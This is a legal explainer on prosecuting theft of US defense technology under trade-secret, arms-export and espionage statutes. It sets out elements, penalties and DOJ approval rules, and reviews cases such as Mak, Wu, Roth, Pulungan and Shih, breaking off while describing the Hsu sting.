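# Prosecuting the theft of defense technology in the United States: trade-secret, arms-export and espionage charges

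## The crimes available when defense technology is stolen

Private companies design and build most American weapons under government contract. When an employee steals a company's technology, federal prosecutors can draw on trade-secret, arms-export and espionage laws. These laws overlap, and the prosecutor's choice among them determines what the government has to prove and how long the thief can spend in prison.

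A hypothetical case shows how these crimes overlap. An engineer works for a company that builds the seeker of an anti-ship missile, the part in the nose that finds the target. She copies a drawing of the seeker onto her personal drive. A month later, she emails it to a foreign firm that has offered her a job.

The drawing is a trade secret if the company took reasonable care to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. If so, the engineer may have committed a crime under the Economic Espionage Act (EEA) when she copied it that evening, before she sent it anywhere. Her crime is theft of trade secrets, under section 1832 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, if she intended someone other than the owner to profit and knew that the owner would be harmed. It is economic espionage, under section 1831, if she intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government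 or a body or agent it controls.

Suppose the drawing also contains technical data, meaning information needed to design, make, operate or repair an item on the Munitions List, the State Department's list of military items. Emailing it abroad without a license then breaks the Arms Export Control Act (AECA) if she knew that doing so was unlawful. The offense is exporting the data, so keeping a copy in her desk drawer would not qualify.

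The Espionage Act applies if a drawing is national defense information, meaning that it relates to the national defense and the government holds it closely. Copying such a drawing with reason to believe that a foreign nation will benefit from it is a crime under section 793 of Title 18. Delivering it to a foreign government or its agents is a much more serious crime under section 794.

An engineer who emails a single drawing of a missile seeker could face trade-secret, arms-export and espionage charges. A missile company keeps its designs secret from competitors, missile seekers are military items, and the Pentagon may well have had the drawing marked "Secret".

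### Classified, controlled and confidential

Her employer is a cleared contractor, a private company that the government has approved to hold classified information for government work. It must store classified papers and run classified computers under government security rules, and it may show classified material only to employees who hold a personal clearance and need the material for their job. The 1995 edition of the Department of Defense's *NISPOM*, which set out such rules, replaced an older industrial security manual.

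Information is classified when an official has formally decided that its disclosure would damage national security and has marked it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Much of what a cleared contractor holds is unclassified, but export controls still cover some of it. An American employee can read unclassified technical data without a clearance but needs a license to send it abroad or give it to a foreigner. The controls depend on what the data describes, so they apply even if the document is unmarked.

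Some military technology is not on the State Department's list. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. CM Trade Law (2025) described a case in which an employee of the Universities Space Research Association sent aviation software to a Chinese university on Commerce's list of restricted foreign parties. The EAR controlled the software even though the US Army had developed it. A prosecutor must therefore determine which agency's rules cover the stolen item before drafting an export charge.

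### What Congress wanted to protect

The Espionage Act is the oldest of these laws. Congress passed it on June 15, 1917, about ten weeks after the United States entered the First World War. The list of protected places in the U.S. Code's *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information* (section 793) still reflects that period, naming forts, torpedo stations, dockyards and telegraph offices. The list also covers any place where someone is making arms under a contract with the United States, and in 1950 Congress added laboratories and places where war materials are the subject of research or development. The statute therefore covers the engineer's workplace even though a private company owns it, and it protects the nation's defense secrets regardless of who has custody of them.

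Congress passed the AECA in 1976 with a different aim. Its stated purpose in the U.S. Code is to further "world peace and the security and foreign policy of the United States" by giving the President control over arms exports and imports. Officials deciding on a license must consider whether the export would feed an arms race, help someone build weapons of mass destruction, support terrorism or make a conflict more likely. These concerns have little to do with theft. If the missile company itself sold the drawing abroad without a license, knowing that to be illegal, it would commit the same crime as its engineer.

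The EEA protects the owners of trade secrets. Congress passed it in 1996 because trade secrets had become more valuable to the country's economy and security and federal law had a gap in protecting them, according to *Economic Espionage*, a chapter of the Justice Manual, the Department of Justice's handbook for its prosecutors. The chapter adds that the Act is not meant to make a federal crime of every theft for which the victim could sue under state law. But prosecutors should not turn a case away only because the victim can sue, since the victim nearly always can and such a rule would defeat what Congress intended. A company that chooses to give away its own secret has lost nothing that the EEA protects, though it may have violated the other two laws.

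The current criminal penalty for violating the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) dates from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, though the regulations are older. The EAR have a similar purpose to the Arms Export Control Act (AECA), but they cover items that civilian buyers might also want.

### Elements, counts and maximum penalties

An element of an offense is a fact that the prosecution must prove beyond a reasonable doubt. If the prosecution fails to prove even one element, the defendant is not guilty of that offense. A count is a single charge in an indictment, the formal accusation that a grand jury issues. One theft can produce many counts because prosecutors may charge each stolen secret separately and may charge the same secret under more than one section of law.

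The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, illustrates both ideas. It did not involve a defense contractor, but prosecutors used the same statutes. Ding had copied more than two thousand pages about Google's AI computing systems. Prosecutors sorted the material into seven categories of trade secret and charged each category twice, once as economic espionage under section 1831 and once as trade-secret theft under section 1832. The jury convicted him on all fourteen counts, as the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced in January 2026. In August the trial judge threw out the seven economic espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*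 (2026). The seven trade-secret theft counts stood. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that Ding is appealing.

The maximum penalties below are for one count against one person. They come from the U.S. Code: *Economic espionage* and the next section, 1832, for trade secrets, *Penalties* for the EAR, *Gathering or delivering defense information to aid foreign government* for section 794, and the sections already named for the rest. For fines under sections 1832 and 793, the Code has only the phrase "fined under this title", which refers to the general limit on fines for serious federal crimes. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2014) gives that limit as $250,000 for section 1832.

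| Charge | What it protects | State of mind required | Maximum prison term | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) | The owner's property | Intent to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, intending or knowing that this will injure the owner | 10 years | $250,000 |
| Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) | The owner's property, against foreign governments | Intending or knowing that the offense will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent | 15 years | $5 million |
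| Unlicensed arms export under the AECA (22 U.S.C. 2778) | Government control of arms | Willfulness | 20 years | $1 million |
| Export in breach of the EAR (50 U.S.C. 4819) | Government control of technology with civilian and military uses | Willfulness | 20 years | $1 million |
| Gathering, passing on or losing defense information (18 U.S.C. 793) | Defense secrets | Depends on the subsection: intent or reason to believe that the information will injure the United States or help a foreign nation; willfulness; or, for losing it, gross negligence | 10 years | $250,000 |
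| Delivering defense information to a foreign government (18 U.S.C. 794) | Defense secrets | Intent or reason to believe that the information will injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life, or death in limited cases | None named in the section |

These maximum penalties do not follow any obvious ranking of harm. An engineer who emails an unclassified drawing abroad, knowing this is illegal, faces up to twenty years in prison, while one who copies a Secret drawing to benefit a foreign nation faces up to ten under section 793, unless prosecutors can show that the engineer delivered it or tried to. The maximum prison term for economic espionage is five years shorter than for an export violation, though the charge sounds more serious. Its maximum fine is the largest in the table because Congress raised it from $500,000 to $5 million in 2013, but Congress did not change the prison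 term.

Companies face steeper fines than individuals under the EEA. The maximum for economic espionage is $10 million or three times the secret's value to the company that stole it, including the research costs it avoided, whichever is greater. The maximum for ordinary trade-secret theft is the greater of $5 million or three times that value.

Only section 794 allows a death sentence, and since 1994 Congress has limited it to two situations. In the first, the offense led a foreign power to identify an American agent, who died as a result. In the second, the information directly concerned certain subjects, including nuclear weapons, military satellites, war plans, codes and "any other major weapons system". A prosecutor could at least argue that a missile seeker belongs in the last group. A 1950 law, printed with the U.S. Code's *Espionage and Censorship* chapter, gives prosecutors ten years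 to indict under sections 793 and 794, twice the usual federal limit. The ten-year limit does not apply to capital offenses.

Ding's seven remaining counts carry a combined maximum of seventy years, but a judge must consult the advisory Sentencing Guidelines and does not have to make the prison terms consecutive.

### Who decides what to charge

Each federal district has a United States attorney, its chief federal prosecutor, whose office ordinarily brings the case. In national security matters, the Justice Department's National Security Division in Washington supervises that office. For example, three lawyers from the San Francisco office tried Ding's case with one from the Division's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section.

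The *National Security* chapter of the Department of Justice's Justice Manual lists the statutes under which a US attorney needs the National Security Division's express approval before starting a prosecution. The list includes economic espionage, the entire Espionage Act chapter of the US Code, the Arms Export Control Act and the Export Control Reform Act. It also includes acting as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General, which prosecutors sometimes charge instead of these offenses or alongside them. The US attorney must also consult the Counterintelligence and Export Control Section before seeking a search warrant, making an arrest, opening a grand jury investigation or presenting an indictment, and before dropping a count, filing a plea agreement or deciding not to prosecute.

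Economic espionage charges are subject to a stricter rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Policy with regard to bringing charges under the Economic Espionage Act*, the Attorney General, the Deputy Attorney General or the head of the National Security Division or the Criminal Division must personally approve them. The rule originated in 1996, while Congress was considering the Act, when Attorney General Janet Reno promised the Senate in writing that for five years a senior official would approve every prosecution under it, including those for trade-secret theft. After that promise expired in October 2001, the Department of Justice renewed the requirement only for section 1831, the economic espionage provision.

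Theft of trade secrets is therefore the only charge in the table that a US attorney can normally bring without permission from the Justice Department in Washington. The manual "strongly" urges prosecutors to consult the department's computer crime and intellectual property specialists first, but does not require it. Whatever the statute, however, the US attorney must ask the Counterintelligence and Export Control Section how to treat a case if there is a reasonable question whether it affects national security, as there would be with the theft of a missile drawing. Consultation is also required whenever classified information plays a role in the decision to prosecute.

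A US attorney doesn't need the Division's approval to prosecute an arms shipment with no bearing on foreign relations, such as a few smuggled guns. If an illegal arms export is about to happen and there is no time to ask for approval, the US attorney may do whatever is needed to prevent it, which often means seizing the goods.

The manual lists what prosecutors should weigh for both EEA offenses: the scope of the crime and any sign of a foreign government's involvement, the economic injury to the owner, the type of secret, how well a civil suit would work, and whether a prosecution would deter others. An employee's illegal export can also expose the employer to charges. Under the policy in the manual, a company that promptly reports an export violation, cooperates fully and fixes the cause can presume that it will not be prosecuted or fined, unless there are aggravating facts such as the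 export of military items to a hostile power. In April 2025, for example, the department announced that it would not prosecute the Universities Space Research Association over its former employee's exports, under the Division's policy on self-reporting.

This review depends on a fairly small and shrinking group of specialists. NOTUS's *Inside the ‘Brain Drain’ of Counterintelligence Prosecutors at DOJ* reported on departures from the Counterintelligence and Export Control Section. David Laufman, who led the section from late 2014 to early 2018, called the scale of the losses "potentially very damaging" to national security.

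## Charging an arms-export offense when the stolen data are unclassified but controlled

To prove a charge under the Arms Export Control Act (AECA), prosecutors must establish four elements: a willful act, an export or attempted export, an article on the Munitions List, and the lack of a license (Judge Smith, *United States v. Mak*, 2012).

The lack of a license is the easiest element for prosecutors to prove, and the disputes are about the other three. The State Department issues the licenses and can check whether it granted one, and people who steal drawings do not usually apply for one. The United States suspended munitions exports to China after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, and the department will not grant a license for them, as Chief Judge Lynch noted in *United States v. Zhen Zhou Wu* (2013).

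### Technical data

The Munitions List covers technical data as well as hardware. The State Department's rules under the AECA, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), define the term in *§ 120.33 Technical data* (eCFR). The definition extends to development and testing and explicitly includes blueprints and drawings. Older court opinions cite different section numbers because the State Department rearranged the definitions in 2022 (*International Traffic in Arms Regulations*).

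The definition excludes the general science and engineering that schools and universities teach, basic marketing information, general descriptions of a system, and anything in the public domain. "Public domain" has a narrower meaning here than in copyright law. The information must be published and generally available, for instance in a bookshop, library or patent, or at a conference open to the public. University research also qualifies if scientists would ordinarily publish the results, but not if the researchers accept limits on publication or government funding comes with controls on access.

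Export controls apply long before a weapon is finished. John Roth, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, consulted on an Air Force project to control the flight of small military drones with plasma devices. He argued that his data did not concern a military article because the next tests would use commercially available aircraft. Judge Martin (2011) rejected this argument in *United States v. Roth*, writing for the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee. The definition covers design and development, so it includes every stage of a project meant to produce a military drone.

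### Exports by email, by suitcase and across a desk

Under 22 C.F.R. § 120.50, an export includes taking a defense article out of the country "in any manner". This covers emailing controlled data abroad or carrying it on a laptop. When Roth flew to China in May 2006 to give lectures, he took a paper report, a flash drive of project reports and a laptop holding a proposal that contained controlled Boeing data. Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip. The jury still convicted him of exporting the proposal, and the Sixth Circuit upheld that conviction because jurors could infer that he knew what the proposal contained.

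Releasing technical data to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export", even if the data never leave the country. US citizens and green-card holders are not foreign persons. The release counts as an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency, according to the regulations as reprinted on the website CustomsMobile. An engineer who shows a controlled drawing to a French colleague who used to be an Iranian citizen has exported it to both France and Iran. Discussing the data or handing over a password that opens the file can also be a release.

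Much of the case against Roth involved unclassified but controlled data. One of his research assistants in Knoxville, Xin Dai, was a Chinese citizen. In their pretrial brief in *US v. Roth*, prosecutors based six counts on six weekly reports that another assistant had emailed to Dai.

An American engineer who sends a drawing to an American colleague in another state has not exported it, according to the eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*. The section also exempts data under end-to-end encryption, but only if the intended recipient is the sender, a US person in the United States, or someone authorized to receive the data. A thief who encrypts a file for an unauthorized foreign buyer therefore does not qualify for the exception.

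The case of Quadrant Magnetics, a Kentucky company, shows why prosecutors need a law that covers emails. Quadrant sent drawings of magnets for military equipment to manufacturers in China. The drawings belonged to two other American companies. The Justice Department's *Three Arrested for Illegal Scheme to Export Controlled Data* announced charges including wire fraud and AECA violations. Prosecutors also charged smuggling. The judge dismissed that count in July 2024 because the smuggling statute covers only material goods, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Law Banning Export Smuggling Doesn't Cover Emails, Federal Court Says* (2024).

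In March 2025, the judge declared a mistrial after finding that the government had withheld relevant documents, according to Wilson (2025) in *Mistrial Declared In Magnet Co. Export Control Violation Case*. The Louisville television station WDRB reported that the company's president and a codefendant pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud, which carries at most five years in prison. In the *Quadrant Magnetics LLC Plea Agreement* (2025), the company admitted conspiring to send controlled drawings to China without a license and conspiring to commit visa fraud. It agreed to pay $2.33 million in all and to destroy the disputed drawings it held in China.

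### Who decides that an item is on the list

The Munitions List mostly describes kinds of item, such as "riflescopes manufactured to military specifications", and does not name products. Chief Judge Easterbrook (2009), in *USA v. Doli Pulungan*, thought this sensible because a list of every model would miss some and manufacturers keep changing the names. But someone then has to decide whether a particular scope or drawing fits the description.

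The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls first decides whether an item is on the U.S. Munitions List. A manufacturer in doubt can ask it for a "commodity jurisdiction" determination. The Directorate consults other agencies, including the Defense and Commerce Departments, and does not publish the answer. GE Aviation requested a determination in 2017 for a magnet at issue in the Quadrant case, and the Directorate found that the magnet was "specially designed" for defense articles, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Defendants in Criminal Case Argue ITAR Specially Designed Provision Unconstitutionally Vague* (2024). In a prosecution, the Directorate can also certify to the court that the item was on the list at the time of the alleged export.

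Under the AECA, courts cannot review the designation of defense articles "in regulations," so a defendant cannot argue that military riflescopes are harmless and should not be on the list. Prosecutors used to argue that courts also could not review a certification that specific information was technical data, as the U.S. government did in its trial brief in Chi Mak's case. On that view, an official could settle an element of the crime by writing a letter after the arrest.

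Writing for the Seventh Circuit, Easterbrook rejected the argument. Doli Pulungan had tried to export 100 riflescopes to Indonesia. At his trial, an official testified that the Directorate considered the model military but would not say which specifications it met, and the judge told the jury to treat the point as settled. Easterbrook reasoned that the bar on review covers only designations made in a regulation, and no regulation mentioned this model. He compared keeping a designation in a desk drawer until a criminal trial to the methods of totalitarian regimes. Export Law Blog's *Seventh Circuit Reverses Export Conviction In Rifle Scope Case* called the decision a "complete smack-down" of a theory the government had advanced in most of its recent prosecutions. But the court reversed the conviction because the proof of willfulness was too weak, so it did not strictly need to decide who classifies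 a riflescope.

The First Circuit did need to settle the question in *Zhen Zhou Wu*. Wu and his former wife, Yufeng Wei, ran a company that bought electronic parts in the United States and shipped them to customers in China. Two counts concerned phase shifters, microchips that shift the timing of a wave to line it up with another. The relevant category covered parts "specifically designed or modified" for military electronics, except those in normal commercial use.

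Government agencies had disagreed about these chips. In 2002 the Commerce Department classified them as dual-use, with both civilian and military uses. In 2003 a Defense Department committee told the manufacturer privately that they belonged under the State Department's rules. Wu's company shipped them in June 2006. The Directorate issued a determination on one model 18 months later. It never issued one for the other model but certified before trial that the list covered it.

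The trial judge told jurors not to consider whether the State Department was right, but only whether the Secretary of State had determined that the chips were on the list at the time of export. The First Circuit vacated both counts because presence on the list is an element of the crime, which the jury must find beyond a reasonable doubt under the regulations in force on the day of the export. Lynch compared this to the law on short-barreled shotguns, under which a man who wrongly believes that his shotgun is short enough to need registering has a guilty mind but has committed no crime. The judge's error could have changed the verdict, because the defendants had disputed the classification and two departments had disagreed about it.

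The holding in *Wu* is limited because the First Circuit objected to the timing of the determinations and left open how far the bar on review protects a determination made before the export. The court also rejected the claim that the category was too vague to enforce, since Wu had presented himself as an expert in export compliance and his suppliers had warned the company in writing that the chips were subject to State Department controls. Wu's conspiracy conviction survived. People can conspire to export a listed item even if the item turns out not to be on the list, so conspiracy is a useful second charge when the classification is doubtful.

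### The two documents in Chi Mak's case

A year before *Wu*, in the case of Chi Mak, the Ninth Circuit had accepted certifications made after the arrest. Mak was a senior engineer at Power Paragon, a California contractor that designs and builds electrical systems for Navy ships and submarines. On October 28, 2005, agents arrested his brother and sister-in-law at Los Angeles airport before they could board a flight to Hong Kong. Their luggage contained a CD with three encrypted files that Mak had given his brother.

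The export charges rested on two documents that Mak had written. One concerned the Quiet Electric Drive, a project to reduce the noise that can reveal a submarine or warship, and the other discussed solid-state power switches for Navy vessels. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to violate the AECA, an attempted export of each document, acting as an agent of a foreign government, and lying to a federal agent. Neither attempt count required the document to arrive in China. In May 2007 the jury convicted him on every count it considered.

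Mak's main defense was that the information was public. His witnesses, some his co-authors, testified that the documents were not technical data. Prosecutors had argued before trial that the public-domain exclusion could not apply, because China was under an arms embargo. The judge nevertheless instructed the jury that the government had to prove the information was not in the public domain. A document would fall outside the controls only if all its information was public. Prosecutors pointed out that the most relevant patent did not disclose what was in the Quiet Electric Drive document.

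But the judge also instructed jurors to accept as true that both documents contained information required for the design or production of defense articles. Mak argued on appeal that this instruction denied him due process by relieving the government of its burden to prove that the information was not in the public domain. Smith disagreed. He reasoned that technical data must be both required for a defense article and not public, and that the judge had taken only the first of these questions away from the jury.

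Mak argued that the AECA violates the First Amendment by restricting speech because of its content. Smith replied that the rules define technical data by its function, without regard to message or viewpoint, so the law needed only to advance an important government interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. He found that it did, because the government has a strong interest in controlling military information and the rules exempt published work. He quoted an earlier Ninth Circuit decision that control of arms exports would be worth little if it covered equipment but not the blueprints for making it. The point about blueprints is persuasive, but the claim that the law is content-neutral is less so, since officials have to read a document to know whether it needs a license. Mak had also failed to raise the First Amendment at trial, so the appeals court reviewed only for plain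 error.

Finally, Mak argued that he was being punished retroactively, because the government certified the documents eight to eleven months after his arrest. Smith answered that the Munitions List already covered data directly related to warships and that the certification only confirmed this. Under both *Wu* and *Mak*, an item's status depends on the rules at the time of the export, but the cases differ on who applies those rules to the facts. Mak had conceded before trial that the State Department's determination was unreviewable, so the Ninth Circuit did not have to address the objection that succeeded in *Wu*. Where the defendant makes no such concession, prosecutors are safer calling an expert to explain to the jury why the document fits the category.

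### How much law the defendant has to know

The AECA punishes only willful violations, not honest mistakes, but a defendant can act willfully without having read the regulations. The dispute is over whether the defendant must know that the item is on the Munitions List and needs a license, or only that the export is illegal.

Roth signed a subcontract acknowledging that the work was subject to export controls. The university's export control officer told him that the data were controlled and that he could not take anything from the project's second phase abroad. At trial he asked the judge to instruct the jury that the government had to prove he knew the items were on the Munitions List. The judge refused, and the jury convicted him of conspiracy, fifteen export counts and wire fraud.

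The Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions and held that a defendant need only know that the conduct is unlawful. Martin relied on *Bryan v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court read "willfully" that way in a law against dealing in firearms without a license. The Court has required more for tax offenses, because the tax code is so complex that an innocent person could break it by accident. Martin thought that nobody would export military data by accident, since only educated people with unusual access have such data.

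He counted the First, Second, Third and Fourth Circuits as supporting him. The Eighth had apparently disagreed, approving an instruction to acquit unless the defendant knew that the items were on the list and required a license. The Second Circuit's case is weaker support for him. The jury there was told that the defendant must have known that the helicopters he was exporting were subject to the AECA's licensing requirements, which is more than a general awareness of illegality.

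The case of Pulungan, the riflescope buyer, is hard because he believed he was evading a United States arms embargo on Indonesia that had ended in 2005, two years earlier. He planned to hide the destination by shipping through Saudi Arabia, lied to business associates, and offered $1,000 for scopes that shops sold for $700. If the scopes were military, he was actually breaking the licensing rule, but prosecutors had little evidence that he knew about it. The Directorate had told the manufacturer in 2003 that the model was a defense article, but it had not told the public. The best evidence of his knowledge was a retailer's web page stating that it could not export the scope, but Easterbrook observed that Amazon put a similar notice on a chocolate bar.

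The government argued, in effect, that intent to violate one law could substitute for intent to violate another. Marquette University Law School's *Seventh Circuit Criminal Case of the Week* (2009) examines this argument in discussing what follows when a defendant is mistaken about which law he is breaking. Judge Easterbrook refused to treat intent to violate a nonexistent embargo as intent to violate an actual licensing rule, and the court reversed the conviction.

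*Pulungan* conflicts with *Roth* less than it seems to. The government had conceded that "willfully" requires knowledge of the license requirement, and Easterbrook said the court did not need to decide whether that was correct. Without that concession, prosecutors could have argued that Pulungan thought he was acting illegally and that *Roth* requires nothing more. His lawyer could have replied that a mistaken belief that a repealed embargo was still in force is not knowledge. Martin did not have to resolve that question in *Roth*, because people had told Roth about the law that actually applied.

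The choice between these tests will seldom matter for employees of defense contractors, because their employers train them in export rules. The Ninth Circuit considered the evidence that Mak knew he was breaking the law overwhelming, citing his extensive export compliance training. An outside buyer like Pulungan has a better chance of creating doubt about whether he knew.

### Dual-use technology

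If the stolen technology also has civilian uses, the charge may come under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The elements are similar: a willful export of a controlled item without a required license. But whether a license is required depends heavily on the destination. Wu's company also shipped electronic converters that generally didn't need a license for Hong Kong but did for mainland China. Sending them through Hong Kong did not remove the license requirement, because the rules treat goods as exports to China if the exporter intends them to end up there.

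The Commerce Department's control list is often more precise than the Munitions List. The converters in *Wu* were on it because they could operate between minus 55 and 125 degrees Celsius, as the manufacturer's specifications confirmed. The trial judge gave a similar instruction on these counts, telling jurors not to question the department's determinations, but the First Circuit upheld the convictions because nobody seriously disputed that the parts met the list's description.

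Precise wording can still cause trouble, as in the case of Yi-Chi Shih, an engineer who held a position at the University of California, Los Angeles. Shih worked with a Chinese company on microwave chips for a state-owned enterprise that develops military weapons. An associate in Los Angeles posed as the customer and arranged for Cree, an American chipmaker, to make the chips. Shih stated on Cree's export questionnaire that they would not go overseas. He also shared the associate's login to Cree's design portal with his colleagues at the Chinese company. Cree delivered four wafers in December 2013, and prosecutors said that Shih sent them to China in early 2014.

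The EAR controlled chips "rated for operation" above certain levels of frequency and power. A jury convicted Shih on all counts in 2019, but the trial judge acquitted him of the unlicensed export. The judge read "rated" to mean that someone had tested the finished chips before they left the country, and nobody had. Writing for the Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Shih*, Judge Hurwitz (2023) reinstated the verdict. He held that "rated" in ordinary English means designed to perform at a given level, and that the trial judge's reading would let an exporter escape the law by testing the chips abroad.

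Shih also argued that the chips came from fundamental research, which the EAR exempt. But that exemption covers publicly available technology (information), and jurors could find that the chips were commodities (goods). A person who exports a drawing could raise this defense because a drawing is information, but a company's confidential drawing is not publicly available.

On willfulness, Hurwitz quoted an earlier Ninth Circuit decision requiring prosecutors to prove the defendant knew a license was needed. This is stricter than the Sixth Circuit's test under the AECA. But he quoted it while rejecting a claim that the regulations were too vague, and was not deciding the willfulness issue.

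Prosecutors charged Shih under the emergency-powers law that was then the legal basis for the EAR. They would now use the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which they can charge together with the AECA. The Justice Department's *Two Defendants Sentenced to Prison for Conspiring to Illegally Export Weapons* describes two men who pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate both laws by sending weapons to South Sudan.

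### One unclassified drawing

Suppose the missile engineer from the earlier example emails a foreign firm an unclassified drawing of the seeker's housing. The housing is a military part, and a factory would need the drawing to make it, so the drawing is technical data unless it is public. A patent that disclosed everything in the drawing would make it public, but a photograph of the missile in a sales brochure would not. Prosecutors would ask the Directorate for a certification and, after *Wu*, would be wise to have an engineer explain the housing to the jury. If the drawing instead showed an ordinary connector that civilian manufacturers also use, prosecutors might have to charge a violation of the EAR.

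Emailing the drawing to the foreign firm is an export, and if the company's security software blocks the message, she has probably still attempted one. Showing it to a foreign neighbor at home would also be an export. The State Department can confirm that she has no license.

Prosecutors would still have to prove her state of mind. They would look for training records, an export warning printed on the drawing, and signs of concealment such as a private email account. Her best defense is that she thought only classified drawings were restricted. If the jury has a reasonable doubt that she knew the export was illegal, it must acquit her even under the test in *Roth*, because a person who believes in good faith that an export is lawful does not act willfully. If she knew that sending the drawing was illegal but had never heard of the Munitions List, she would be guilty in the Sixth Circuit but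 not under the instruction that the Eighth Circuit approved.

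## Charging theft of trade secrets when no foreign government need be proved

Prosecutors can charge theft of trade secrets under section 1832 without connecting the theft to a foreign government. The charge can apply even if the stolen material never left the country and contains no military data. An engineer who emails her employer's missile drawing abroad may be guilty of this theft even if jurors acquit her of the export charge because they doubt that she knew the export was illegal.

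The offense has five elements, by the Eleventh Circuit's count in a 2022 decision that the Congressional Research Service quotes. Under the current wording of the statute, prosecutors must prove that:

1. the information was a trade secret;
2. it concerned a product or service that someone used, or planned to use, in trade between states or with other countries;
3. the defendant knowingly stole, copied, sent or received it without authorization;
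4. the defendant intended to turn it to the economic benefit of someone other than the owner;
5. the defendant intended the theft to injure the owner, or knew that it would.

The person who benefits can be the thief, a new employer or anyone else except the owner. Prosecutors must prove what the thief intended, but they don't have to prove malice, or that anyone made money or the owner suffered an actual loss. According to a House committee report on the Act, it is enough that the thief was practically certain of causing the owner "some disadvantage", which an engineer who takes drawings to a competitor will struggle to deny.

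Courts disagree about what "knowingly" requires. The Justice Department maintains that a defendant must know the information is proprietary, meaning that it belongs to someone else, but need not know the legal definition of a trade secret or how the owner protected it. The Sixth Circuit took a similar view in 2023. Some judges have required proof that the defendant knew the information had the general attributes of a trade secret. Even on the stricter view, the defendant need not know that the conduct is a crime. The engineer's belief that only classified drawings were restricted will not help her against this charge if she knew that the drawing was her employer's and that she had no permission to take it.

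### Proving that a document is a trade secret

Prosecutors have to specify what the secret is. Thieves often copy whole folders, and some of the contents may be publicly available. When Sergey Aleynikov copied Goldman Sachs's trading software in 2009, he took some open-source programs mixed in with the bank's own code (*United States v. Aleynikov*, 2d Cir. 2012). A broad description of the secret may include material that a defense expert can find in a patent or textbook, while a narrow one is easier to defend but may leave out much of what the thief took.

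The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The Ninth Circuit's examples of such measures are locked rooms, guards, document labels, confidentiality agreements and limiting access to people who need the information. In a Sixth Circuit case about tire-making machines, Goodyear had fenced its factory, made visitors pass a checkpoint and sign confidentiality agreements, and forbidden photographs. The court added that a company does not have to conceal machines from employees and suppliers who need them for their work. This matters for weapons because a missile maker has to share drawings with subcontractors.

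A cleared contractor can usually produce plenty of such evidence because the government requires it to control access to classified work. But an unclassified drawing may be stored on an ordinary office network, where the company's own security practices matter more. If the company left its drawings unmarked and sent them to suppliers without a confidentiality agreement, the defense will point this out.

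The information must get economic value from being secret. That value can be potential, so the owner does not have to show lost sales. Prosecutors can point to what the owner spent developing the information, how much time it would save a competitor, or what a buyer paid for it.

Finally, people who could profit from the information must not generally know it or be able to find it out readily by proper means. The 1996 Act referred only to "the public". The Third Circuit's *United States v. Hsu* (1998) took this to mean the general public, but the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Lange* (2002) questioned that reading, noting that one could just as well insert "educated" or "economically important" before "public". On the Third Circuit's reading, a technique that every sensor engineer knew could still be a secret if ordinary people had never heard of it. In 2016 Congress replaced "the public"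 with "another person who can obtain economic value" from the information. This made prosecution harder, because prosecutors must now show that the technique was not common knowledge in the trade.

That was easy to show in a case the D.C. Circuit (2021) considered. Shan Shi's company needed technical information to make buoyancy modules, which hold up the long steel pipes beneath offshore drilling ships. The information was not publicly available, and he obtained seven documents that came from a competitor. Competitors can legally learn many secrets by buying a product and taking it apart, but they will rarely be able to do this with a missile seeker.

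The Act does not stop an engineer from using general skills in a new job, or a rival from developing the same product independently.

### Secrets that the government helped to pay for

A contractor can own a trade secret even if the Pentagon paid for some or all of the research. The Act defines the owner as whoever holds legal or equitable title to the secret, or a license in it, regardless of who financed it. A contract can leave title with the company and give the government a license to use the data, in which case the company is still an owner whom a theft can injure.

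Showing a trade secret to the government does not make it public. A separate statute, the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a misdemeanor for federal employees to disclose confidential business information. According to the Congressional Research Service, it has mainly been used to protect contractors' information held by the government. A defendant would have a better argument if the contract let the government share the data with rival manufacturers without restriction, because the company might then have trouble showing that it had kept the data secret.

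### Copying, receiving and remembering

The U.S. Code covers copying, photographing, downloading or sending a trade secret without authorization, as well as taking it, because the owner of a stolen drawing usually still has the drawing. It also covers buying, receiving or possessing a secret knowing it was stolen, so prosecutors can charge a rival company that knowingly accepts a stolen drawing.

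One theft can involve several of these acts. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Committing Theft of Trade Secrets*, Hongjin Tan, who worked for an American petroleum company, pleaded guilty to stealing, transmitting and possessing a trade secret.

The Justice Department maintains that memorizing a trade secret can also be theft, but it warns prosecutors in its manual on intellectual property crimes that such cases are difficult. A former employee can claim to have developed the same idea independently, which is hard to disprove without a copied file.

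### Attempts, conspiracies and the Taxol sting

The Act punishes attempt and conspiracy as severely as a completed theft. The leading case on both is *Hsu*. In June 1995 Jessica Chou, a manager at a Taiwanese paper company that wanted to move into biotechnology, asked an undercover FBI agent posing as a technology broker about Taxol, a cancer drug made by Bristol-Myers Squibb. According to the indictment, the company's technical director, Kai-Lo Hsu, told the agent to try paying Bristol-Myers employees for the formulas. Chou offered $400,000 in cash, stock and royalties to a scientist who was pretending to be corrupt while cooperating with the FBI. In June 1997 Hsu and a biotechnology professor, Chester Ho, met the scientist at a Philadelphia hotel and looked through documents stamped "CONFIDENTIAL", and the FBI arrested them there.

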